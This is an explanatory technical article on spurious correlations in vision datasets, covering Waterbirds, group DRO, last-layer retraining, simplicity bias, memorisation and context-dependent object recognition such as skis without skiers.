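# Spurious correlations in training data and the failures of vision networks in rare cases such as heavy occlusion

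## What spurious correlations are and why every training set contains them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not in every situation where people will use the trained system. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture behind them, so a computer vision program trained on them can score well by responding to the grass, but then fail on a cow on a beach. The grass is part of the *context*, which is everything in the image outside the object, including the background, type of scene and neighbouring objects. The cow's head, legs and outline are *core features*, parts of the object itself that stay informative when the surroundings change. A *shortcut* is a decision rule built on a spurious correlation.

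A shortcut such as using grass to recognize cows does little harm on average, because cows nearly always stand on grass. Its errors are concentrated in rare images. Heavy occlusion, where something else hides most of an object, is an especially difficult case. Few core features remain visible, so the network's answer probably depends more than usual on whatever else it has learned to associate with the object.

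### How a vision network learns

A vision network is a mathematical function that takes in the pixels of an image and returns an answer. It has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training usually begins with random parameters and a collection of images that people have labelled. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the cycle that follows. The network makes a prediction, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label, and an optimiser changes the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. Each change is called a gradient step, because the optimiser uses the gradient to determine which direction of change in each parameter raises or lowers the loss. The cycle repeats many times on new batches of images.

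The quantity that training pushes down is an average. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write it in a form that shows where the trouble starts. Sort the training images into groups g, each with one label and one value of the spurious attribute (cows on grass, cows off grass, and so on). Then

average loss = Σ P(g) × L(g),

where P(g) is the share of images in the group and L(g) is the mean loss within it. A group that makes up half a percent of the images carries half a percent of the weight. And nothing in the formula distinguishes an answer that came from the cow from an answer that came from the grass. (Why gradient steps so often settle on the grass when both would do is a question for the controlled Waterbirds experiment.)

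A broken correlation can cause different errors depending on what a network returns. A classifier gives one label to a whole image, and that label can be wrong. Yuille and Liu (2018) point out in *Deep Nets* that this task assumes a foreground object with a limited region of background around it. A detector also has to find the objects, in images where the background may be far larger than anything of interest. It draws a box around each candidate, assigns a class and a confidence score, and reports the candidates that score above a threshold, so it can miss an object entirely. A depth estimator returns a distance for every pixel. Geometry alone does not fix distance in a single flat image, so an estimator that works from one image has to rely on regularities of the world, such as the place where an object touches the ground, and can return a wrong distance when they fail to hold.

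### Why the word "spurious" is disputed

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when there is no causal link between the two variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not change the moonlight. A model could still predict the tide from the moonlight reasonably well, so a correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense can be useful.

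Machine-learning researchers rarely use "spurious" in its causal sense. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found 12 that relied on a causal definition. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it does not carry over to new data (126 papers), it is irrelevant to the task (104), it does harm (80), or a human would not use it (53), and a paper could count more than once. One well-known failure fits all four descriptions. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to respond to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, because the token revealed the hospital and pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

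The definition used here, a link that fails in some situations of use, belongs with the 126. Bell and Wang fairly object that no correlation holds across every imaginable set of images, so the definition is meaningless until someone specifies which situations count. For example, grass is a good cue for a system that will only ever watch one meadow.

Context helps networks recognize objects, although the word "spurious" suggests it is useless. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and tested 35 networks on them. Placing the objects on plain backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When the object was erased and the gap painted over, six representative networks still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.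 Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, found that an older generation of networks needed the background to classify about 35% of their test images correctly. They also trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so that context predicted nothing. That network was much more accurate when object and background disagreed but less accurate on ordinary photographs, a loss that anyone training a network to ignore context should expect.

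### Why no dataset is free of them

Some of these correlations come from physics. Gravity keeps cars on roads, people have legs under them, and objects cast shadows where they stand. A representative sample of the world contains these regularities, and collecting a larger sample only measures them more precisely. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about grazing cows, and add that shortcut opportunities remain when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude.

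Other spurious correlations come from how people take and collect pictures. Yuille and Liu recall that fish were easy to find in Caltech101, an early collection, because no other objects in it had water behind them. In early captioning datasets, giraffes only appeared with trees, and programs trained on those datasets failed to mention a giraffe without a tree. When Yuille and Liu placed a sofa in a computer-generated room and moved the camera around it, a detector's average precision (a summary score from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, perhaps because photographers favour certain angles. Ye and colleagues note that spurious correlations can also arise by chance, because random variation in any finite sample can produce a link that doesn't exist in the wider population.

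A determined collector could fix any one of these correlations, for example by photographing cows on beaches for a month, but there are too many combinations of conditions to fix them all. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a street scene, such as rain, darkness, low sun, a parked van or an open umbrella, can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If we assume, generously, that each fact is true of a tenth of all photographs and that the facts are independent, a million random photographs would contain only about 30,000 of the combinations, under 3%, and two-thirds of the photographs would fall into just 211 of them. Real facts are linked (umbrellas come with rain), which tends to concentrate the photographs in even fewer combinations.

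Yuille and Liu make this argument on a larger scale. A graphics program with 13 settings for a single object, each with 1,000 possible values, can produce 10³⁹ different images, while a person sees roughly 10⁹ in a year. They conclude that no dataset will be large enough for training or testing, and that the missing images will include the dangerous cases. They note that datasets for self-driving cars almost never contain a baby sitting in the road. They make an exception for medical images, where the surroundings vary little and the pancreas is always next to the duodenum. But the example of the pneumonia network and the metal token suggests that consistent anatomy doesn't prevent other kinds of correlations.

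The number of possible combinations matters only if a network has to see a combination in order to handle it. A network that had learned "umbrella" and "night" separately could recognize an umbrella at night the first time it saw one. Yuille and Liu doubted that the networks of 2018 could do this, and hoped for models that build scenes out of reusable parts. More recently, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects into scenes less and less related to them. Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 networks, by about 9 to 19 points between the most and the least similar pairings. This is a real weakness in current models, including ones trained on text as well as images. But accuracy was far from collapsing, which shows that these networks do recombine objects and scenes, though imperfectly.

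### Cues that people do not notice

Networks often rely on cues less obvious than grass, so a careful person can't list all the risks by looking through the training images. Geirhos and colleagues tell a story about laboratory rats that surprisingly seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, but were actually smelling the paint.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fit the training data equally well: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons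 were smaller). A person looking at the images assumes that shape is the intended rule, but nothing in them distinguishes it from the other two.

Geirhos and colleagues build their general account on this. Of all possible decision rules, some fit the training images, and some of those also work on new images drawn in the same way, which is what an ordinary test measures. Both the intended rule and the shortcuts pass that test. Telling them apart requires images that differ systematically from the training set, a difference known as *distribution shift*. Which rule a network learns depends on the combination of its architecture, data, loss function and optimiser. The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit in its first layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned that particular shortcut.

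Networks can detect differences between datasets that people mostly miss. In 2011, Torralba and Efros proposed the task of naming the dataset an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the task with three huge collections of web images. A network named the right collection 84.7% of the time, and even one with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty volunteers, all with a background in machine learning, averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the training images for as long as they liked. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

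Liu and He suspected that the networks were using technical traces to tell the collections apart, so they blurred the images, added noise, shifted the colours and shrank them. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, and they concluded that such traces were not the main factor. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that Liu and He missed one such trace. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and resizing them all to a common format leaves faint patterns that survive blurring and noise. Networks could sort the collections well even on computer-generated images with no meaningful content. When Saleknia and Sabokrou instead grouped real images by content, without telling the program which collection each came from, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because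 a program forming its own groups may well separate animals from buildings and ignore a subtler difference between collections. If Saleknia and Sabokrou are right, specialists using sensible tests for hidden cues still missed the largest one.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that widely used vision networks record an image's compression type and camera model as well as what it shows. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a 2015 study in which Model and Shamir detected bias in older collections of object images by cutting a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each image and using only the patches.

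### How averages hide rare failures

The *miss rate* is the share of objects present that a detector fails to report. A *false alarm* is a detection where there is no object. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding threshold or false-alarm level.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a certain disease, researchers often report the *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of diseased cases caught against the share of healthy cases wrongly flagged, at every possible score threshold. The area equals the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

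*Occlusion level* is the share of an object hidden by something else. Studies measure it using the object's outline, its bounding box, or a count of visible body parts, and they set their own thresholds for "heavy" occlusion, so their figures are rarely directly comparable.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of ordinary objects and 60% of objects in a rare condition that makes up 0.5% of cases. Its overall miss rate is 0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 60%, or about 2.3%. If it missed every rare case, that rate would rise only to about 2.5%. A second detector that missed 2.4% of objects in both groups would look slightly worse than the first on a leaderboard, though it would be 25 times less likely to miss a rare case. AUC has the same weakness because it averages over pairs of cases.

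Researchers usually address this by reporting *worst-group accuracy* beside the average. They split the test images into groups, including the *minority groups* in which the usual correlation does not hold, and report the lowest accuracy of any group. In the notation above, this corresponds to the largest L(g) instead of the weighted sum. However, someone must already know which groups to make, and hidden cues like the resizing patterns are no help in identifying them.

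Testers also need to find enough rare cases. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in the rare condition is below 1%, they need about 300 rare cases without a miss, because a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would miss none of 300 cases only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the condition appears in 0.5% of images, finding 300 cases means collecting about 60,000 images at random. If the detector misses one case, testers need 473 rare cases in total, or nearly 95,000 images. The cases must also be independent, so 300 consecutive video frames of the same half-hidden cyclist are closer to one case than to 300.

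### Four questions to ask of a failure

Showing that a network failed on an unusual image because it learned a spurious correlation takes a lot of work. The claim can be divided into four questions.

1. Is the correlation in the data? Counting can settle this, or training a network on the suspected cue alone.
2. Does the network use it? This takes an intervention, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks*, define as deliberately changing one variable in a system to observe the effect on another. Put the same cow on sand and see whether the answer changes.
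3. Does the network fail when the correlation breaks? It may use a cue and still get by on core features when the cue is gone. A *cue-conflict test*, on images where the suspected cue points to one answer and the truth is another, is the most direct check.
4. Did harm follow in use?

Networks can differ in how much they rely on a correlation in their training data, as experiments by Xiao and colleagues show. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, so that guessing would be right 11% of the time. Networks trained only on the backgrounds reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, which shows that the correlation is in the data. But when tested on backgrounds alone, networks trained on all of ImageNet scored only 12 to 21%, while networks trained on ordinary images from just the nine classes scored 42 to 46%. Much the same correlation was available to both, but the networks trained on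 just the nine classes relied on it far more, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain why.

They then pasted each object onto a background from a random class. Because cutting and pasting can itself confuse a network, they compared the results with those for the same objects pasted onto new backgrounds of the right class. The mismatched backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet networks and 13 to 22 for the others. Failures were more common when they searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, they found one that made the network name the background's class.

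None of this answers the fourth question. A network that fails on a benchmark may never encounter the images that cause the failure once it is in use, or a radar, a driver or a radiologist may catch the mistake. When someone is harmed in a situation where laboratory tests showed the network could fail, investigators may lack the records to show which cue it was using.

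## Waterbirds: how training absorbs a correlation in a controlled experiment

Waterbirds is a set of composite photographs in which the background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it so that they could set the strength of a correlation themselves and then watch what training did with it. They started from a collection of bird photographs that comes with an exact outline of every bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, counted as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a photograph of ocean or lake, or of bamboo or broadleaf forest. The network's task is to say which kind of bird it is. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

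| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

In the test images, half of each kind of bird appear on land and half on water, so there are enough rare cases to measure. Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting the four groups' test accuracies by their shares of the training set. A program that classified birds only by the background would therefore score 95% on average and 0% on both minority groups.

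For waterbirds on land, the background is associated with the wrong class. In addition, 77% of all training images show landbirds, so answering "landbird" when the bird is hard to identify gives the best average accuracy. Some of the errors in this group probably come from this class imbalance rather than the background.

### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, on Waterbirds. Ordinary training gave 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% worst-group accuracy, where random guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%.

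They compared this with *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. With L(g) again standing for the mean loss in group g, and θ for the network's parameters, the two objectives are

ordinary training: choose θ to minimise Σ P(g) × L(g)

group DRO: choose θ to minimise the largest L(g) over all groups g.

The group sizes P(g) no longer appear in the second line, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land whenever their loss is the highest. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it draws an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step multiplied by the group's weight. Groups with a high loss gain influence until their loss falls.

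The results depend heavily on how long the network trains and how strongly a penalty keeps its parameters small. The penalty is a term added to the loss that grows with the squared size of the parameters. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the average first and the worst group second. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training regime | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
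|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| 300 epochs, usual penalty | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| Best settings found | 97.0 / 63.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |

After one epoch of ordinary training, the network scores 93.8 and 6.7, close to the 95 and 0 of a program that uses only the background. Three hundred epochs later, it classifies every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassifies four in ten new images of waterbirds on land.

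Group DRO also does worse with long training and the usual penalty. A network large enough to fit every training image drives the loss towards zero in all four groups, so minimizing the largest loss becomes almost the same as minimizing the average. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and few of the blond people were men, both methods ended at 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO therefore needs something to keep the network from fitting every image, such as a strong penalty or stopping training early. Sagawa and colleagues improved the results further by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant, because accuracy drops more between training and test images in small groups. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land, and adding it raised worst-group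 accuracy on the bird images from 84.6% to 90.5%.

### The first gradient step in numbers

Logistic regression, about the simplest model that can be trained by gradient steps, is enough to show why a network relies on the background so early in training, even though the bird is the more reliable cue. The model multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the class from the sign of the score.

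Code the two kinds of bird as y = +1 and y = −1. The background cue b has size 1 and agrees with the label in 95 of 100 examples, so b = y in those and b = −y in the other five. The core cue c stands for the look of the bird. It has size 0.5 and always agrees, so c = 0.5y. The score is

s = w_b × b + w_c × c,

and the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−ys)), which is small when the score is large and has the right sign.

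Both weights start at zero. Every score is then zero, the model gives each answer a probability of one half, and every example has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. In logistic regression an example pushes a weight by the probability given to the wrong answer, times the label, times the cue. Averaging over all examples gives the first gradients (signed so that a positive number means the weight goes up):

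background: ½ × (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1) = 0.45

core: ½ × 0.5 = 0.25.

With a step of size 1, these become the new weights. Multiplying each score by the label, so that positive means right, we get

majority: 0.45 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.575 (right)

minority: −0.45 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.325 (wrong).

The core cue always agreed with the label but still received the smaller weight. A gradient step increases a cue's weight according to both how often the cue agrees with the label and how large it is, meaning how strongly it shows up in the numbers the model works with at the start. A large expanse of water may well show up more strongly than the shape of a beak. In this example, the core cue would need a size of about 0.95 for the model to classify the minority correctly after one step.

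*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a theorem of the same form for a mathematical approximation of neural networks. If the network learns the spurious feature faster than the core feature, then for a period at the start of training the expected loss stays below log 2 for the majority and above log 2 for the minority. (In the example above, the losses after one step are 0.45 and 0.87.) The toy model adds up cues, and real networks can do something similar. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a network's scores on a Waterbirds image were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone.

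### What longer training changes

At first, further steps lower the minority score, to −0.55 after the second step and about −1.1 after the tenth. But each example changes the weights less as the model gets better at classifying it. The majority examples therefore gradually lose their influence, while the five misclassified minority examples keep nearly all of theirs, raising the core weight and lowering the background weight. The minority score reaches its lowest point after about 16 steps and turns positive after roughly 90. Average accuracy stays at 95% from the first step until then, so it doesn't reveal any of these changes.

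The background weight settles near 1.47 instead of returning to zero. That value is half the natural logarithm of 19, because the background matches the label 19 times for every time it doesn't. The core weight keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Suppose training continues until the core cue contributes twice as much to the score as the background does. The model then classifies every fully visible minority example correctly, but if something covers more than half of the core cue, it again predicts the class that matches the background. A test on unobstructed birds would not reveal this. The model is far too simple to predict how much occlusion would make a real network fail, but it shows how a correlation can stay in the weights after the errors it caused have gone.

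Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) analysed almost the same four-group example in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They were puzzled that trained models rely on backgrounds even when the core cue is always right. If gradient steps continue forever, logistic regression approaches the *max-margin classifier*, the one that keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the boundary between the two answers. In the four-group example, that classifier ignores the background completely.

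Nagarajan and colleagues found two causes. The first is the slowness just described, which they call a statistical skew. The more unequal the groups are in size, the longer gradient descent needs to undo its early reliance on the background, and real training stops long before then. The second, a geometric skew, would remain even with unlimited training time. Real data has thousands of different examples instead of four points, and separating many varied examples takes larger weights than separating a few. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background for most of the data and learning other features only well enough to separate the few exceptions. To check that this happens in practice, they sorted handwritten digits into two classes, added a two-valued cue like a background colour, and reversed the cue at test time. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell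 steadily as they strengthened the correlation in training, although the digits alone were enough to separate the classes.

### Memorising the exceptions

A large network can memorise the few exceptions. Each photograph contains accidental details that no other photograph shares, such as a particular pattern of ripples or leaves. The network can use these details to correct its answer on one training image without changing its answers on others. No training errors then remain that would make it learn to use the bird. New photographs of waterbirds on land have different accidental details, so the memorised corrections don't help the network classify them.

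Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, proved this idea for a linear model with a core cue, a spurious cue and many random noise features that let it memorise examples. Of all the solutions that fit the training data, long training favours the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, and each memorised example adds to that sum. A solution based on the spurious cue has to memorise only the minority, so its sum grows with the size of the minority, while a solution based on a noisy core cue has to memorise a fixed share of all the examples, so its sum grows with the size of the whole dataset. In Waterbirds, a rule that used the background perfectly would leave 184 + 56 = 240 exceptions, about 5% of the training images. A rule based on the bird would leave fewer only if it failed on a smaller share.

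If this argument is right, extra capacity can do harm, because a model too small to memorise has to find a rule that works for every group. Sagawa and colleagues tested this with the training loss reweighted so that all four groups counted equally. On Waterbirds, they trained models on between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of features from a fixed network. The model with 90 combinations had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, while the models large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4%. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the large ones exceeded 60%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

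Large models are not worse in general. Without the reweighting, worst-group error on Waterbirds was around 44% at every model size. With a strong penalty on the weights, larger models seemed to do better on Waterbirds, though not on CelebA. On artificial data with groups of equal size, extra capacity helped the worst group. Extra capacity did harm when combined with a large majority and a spurious cue that was less noisy than the core cue. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this last condition need not hold in real images.

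Their proof also suggests why reweighting stops working. Once a model can fit every training example, a logistic regression trained for long enough approaches the same max-margin solution however the examples are weighted. Removing majority examples does change the solution, because a model that uses the core cue then has less to memorise. Cutting every Waterbirds group down to 56 images leaves 224, under 5% of the training set. Large models trained on this balanced subset matched or beat the best models trained on all the data.

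### Simplicity bias

Another explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to settle on simpler features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if separating the classes with it takes a boundary with fewer straight pieces. If one class lies to the left and the other to the right, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, it takes four.

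Shah and colleagues trained a network on images in which one class showed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. After training, they shuffled one half at a time among the images. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's performance to chance, but shuffling the vehicles made no difference, which showed that the network had ignored them entirely. In a further test on artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when more complex features were better predictors. Training several networks and combining their answers did not help.

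Shah and colleagues suggest that networks may rely on backgrounds for the same reason, but this is a conjecture, and nobody has counted the straight pieces needed to tell a forest from a lake or a gull from a crow. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier evidence for simplicity bias came from partly artificial datasets, because researchers lacked a general definition of a feature. They supply one and rigorously establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because the models that Nagarajan and colleagues studied relied on a spurious cue even when the core cue was equally simple and more reliable.

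### Core features that the network learned but underused

Kirichenko and colleagues asked what networks learn when they fail on minority groups. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlation strengths, then tested each network on the usual test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Training images | Usual test images | Grey background |
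|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained with no minority examples scored 38.4% on the usual images, worse than guessing, but it recognised birds shown on grey almost as well as a network that had never seen a misleading background. It had the information about the bird but gave it too little weight when a background was present.

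The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it had no background correlation to learn, but it scored about as badly on the usual test images as the one trained with 95% matching, presumably because it had never seen scenery of any kind. A low worst-group score therefore does not by itself prove that a network uses a shortcut. The comparison between 50% and 95% matching is better evidence, because the images are of the same kind and only the proportions differ.

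If the fault lies in how the network weights its features, changing only the weights should fix it. In a classifier like ResNet-50, many layers turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer classifies those features much as the logistic regression above does. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set of images in which all four groups were equally large. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

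The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have already learned some features of birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test without pretraining, on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the simple half correlated perfectly with the label, the networks got every mismatched image wrong, as Shah and colleagues would expect. Training a new last layer still recovered the complex half well when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, a new last layer recovered the complex half in every case. So a network can fail to learn a core feature, but in these experiments that happened only when the correlation was perfect and the core feature was much harder to learn than the spurious one.

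### How few examples it takes

In Waterbirds, the misleading correlation holds in 95% of the training images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, studied correlations that appear in only a few images. They took three standard datasets of 50,000 to 60,000 small images, added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a patch of random noise, to a few images of one class, and trained networks as usual. Then they added the same pattern to the test images and counted how often it raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1.

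For the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered training images were enough to raise this share markedly. Networks generally learned patterns spread over the whole image more easily than small squares in a corner. Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem, but accuracy dropped significantly when all the test images had the pattern. Keeping the weights small and adding random noise to the training images both reduced the effect.

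Memorising one image can also change how a network classifies others. In the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues, memorising affects only the memorised image, because the noise features of different images hardly overlap. But if an accidental detail appears in another image, the weight attached to it affects that prediction too. Yang and colleagues describe a face classifier whose training set included a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background. When a condition is rare in the training set, the network may have too few examples to learn to handle it, and it may also learn a false rule from whatever else those examples have in common.

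### What the remedies need

Group DRO, like worst-group accuracy, requires knowing the groups in advance, and it also needs a group label for every training image. Imperfect labels can still help. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether a person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. Retraining the last layer needs far fewer group labels, only those for a small balanced set. But Kirichenko and colleagues note that almost all methods, including those advertised as working without group labels, use a group-labelled validation set to choose their settings. The Waterbirds validation set is also balanced, while a sample of real photographs would not be, so published scores probably overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Researchers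 have become more open about their use of group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) includes a comparison table that shows whether each method uses them in training, validation or both.

Many remedies also need minority examples in the training data. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested several of them on Waterbirds with the 240 mismatched images removed. The worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, because a group with no images has no loss to minimise. All but one of the other existing methods also got worse. Swapping backgrounds creates the missing combinations, but it only helps if the spurious feature is the background and a program can separate the background from the object.

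Some methods try to do without background labels by using the network's own behaviour. MaskTune (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) trains a network normally, covers the parts of each training image that contributed most to its answer, and trains for one more epoch so that the network has to find other evidence. The method covers the strongest cue whether or not it is spurious, so if a network already relies on the bird, it will cover the bird. "Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing" uses differences in loss early in training, which can separate minority from majority images. But wrongly labelled images also tend to have a high loss, and giving them more weight would do harm.

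The choice of training images of waterbirds on land seems to matter about as much as their number. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compared ways to pick a smaller training set from Waterbirds. A random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Changing the shares of the four groups to match those in the paper's own selection, where the bird and background were mismatched in 18.8% of the images, raised it to 63.7%. With the same shares, choosing the difficult images in each group lowered it to 52.2%, and choosing the easy ones gave 64.0%. The paper's own method, which looks for variety in what the images contain, did better than any of these.

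Group DRO and last-layer retraining both lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by about four points, a drop in ordinary use like the one Xiao and colleagues found. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that such a trade-off exists for a linear model, because relying on a spurious feature can lower the loss on test data drawn in the same way as the training data. Whether to accept the lower average depends on how serious an error on the mismatched 5% would be.

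## Objects photographed without their usual surroundings

Researchers can control a correlation exactly by pasting birds onto backgrounds, but the cut edges and mismatched lighting are also new to the network. Natural photographs avoid this problem, but when an object appears in an unusual place, something besides its surroundings has usually changed too.

### Skis without skiers

In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020), Singh, Mahajan and colleagues studied objects that usually appear together. They used COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 171 kinds of object and material. More than 2,000 of its 82,783 training images show skis with a person, and only 29 show skis without one.

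To check whether a network uses such correlations, Singh and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on four-fifths of the training images and examined its predictions on the rest. For an object b and a possible companion z, they calculated

bias(b, z) = (average predicted probability of b when b and z are both present) ÷ (average predicted probability of b when b is present without z).

For each object, they considered only companions that appeared in at least 20% of the object's images and chose the one with the highest ratio. They then kept the 20 pairs with the strongest bias.

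They tested each pair on two sets of photographs, one showing the object with its companion and the other showing it alone. Both sets also included every test photograph without the object. The classifier ranked the images by its predicted probability, and the score is average precision in percent, which is high when images of the object rank near the top. The last column shows the effect of feature splitting, their remedy.

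| Object (companion) | Bias ratio | With companion | Without | Without, after feature splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis (person) | 2.28 | 91.5 | 2.8 | 27.0 |
| Skateboard (person) | 7.36 | 91.3 | 14.8 | 34.4 |
| Microwave (oven) | 2.08 | 60.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| Car (road) | 1.94 | 79.7 | 36.7 | 36.6 |
| Cup (dining table) | 1.76 | 68.1 | 33.0 | 27.4 |
| Mean of all 20 pairs | | 66.2 | 24.5 | 28.8 |

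The fall from 91.5 to 2.8 for skis exaggerates the problem because so few test images show skis without a person. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, rebuilt the experiment from scratch and published the counts. The test images include 984 with skis and a person, 9 with skis alone and 39,511 without skis. Suppose 50 of the images without skis score higher than the typical ski image, both for skis with a person and for skis alone. Once half the images of skis with a person had been found, their ranking would contain 492 correct images and 50 wrong ones, so 91% would be correct. At the same point, the ranking for skis alone would contain four or five correct images and the same 50 wrong ones, or about 8% correct. A classifier that recognised skis equally well in both situations could therefore show nearly the same gap. The bias ratio of 2.28 doesn't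 have this problem and suggests a real but much smaller effect.

Even that ratio may not be entirely due to the missing person. Singh and colleagues note that photographs of skateboards with people tend to share a viewpoint, while skateboards alone appear from more varied angles.

### Separating an object from its companion

Feature splitting changes how the network learns from the rare images. The last layer of the network, a ResNet-50, classifies an image from 2,048 features. Singh and colleagues divide these into two halves, x_o and x_s, with their own weights, so that

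score = W_o × x_o + W_s × x_s.

When a training image shows skis with a person, the network uses and updates both halves. When it shows skis alone, the method replaces x_s with its average over the last ten batches and blocks changes to W_s, so the network can reduce its loss only by recognising the skis with the first half. The method also multiplies the loss on these images by the square root of the ratio of images with the companion to images without it, or by 3 if that is larger. For skis, the factor is about 8.7. At test time the network uses both halves, so a person in the image can still help it recognise skis.

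Average precision without the companion rose from 24.5 to 28.8, while average precision with it slipped from 66.2 to 66.0. Nearly all of the gain came from five kinds of sports equipment that usually appear with a person: skis, skateboards, baseball gloves, sports balls and tennis rackets. For seven of the 20 objects, including cups and clocks, average precision without the companion fell.

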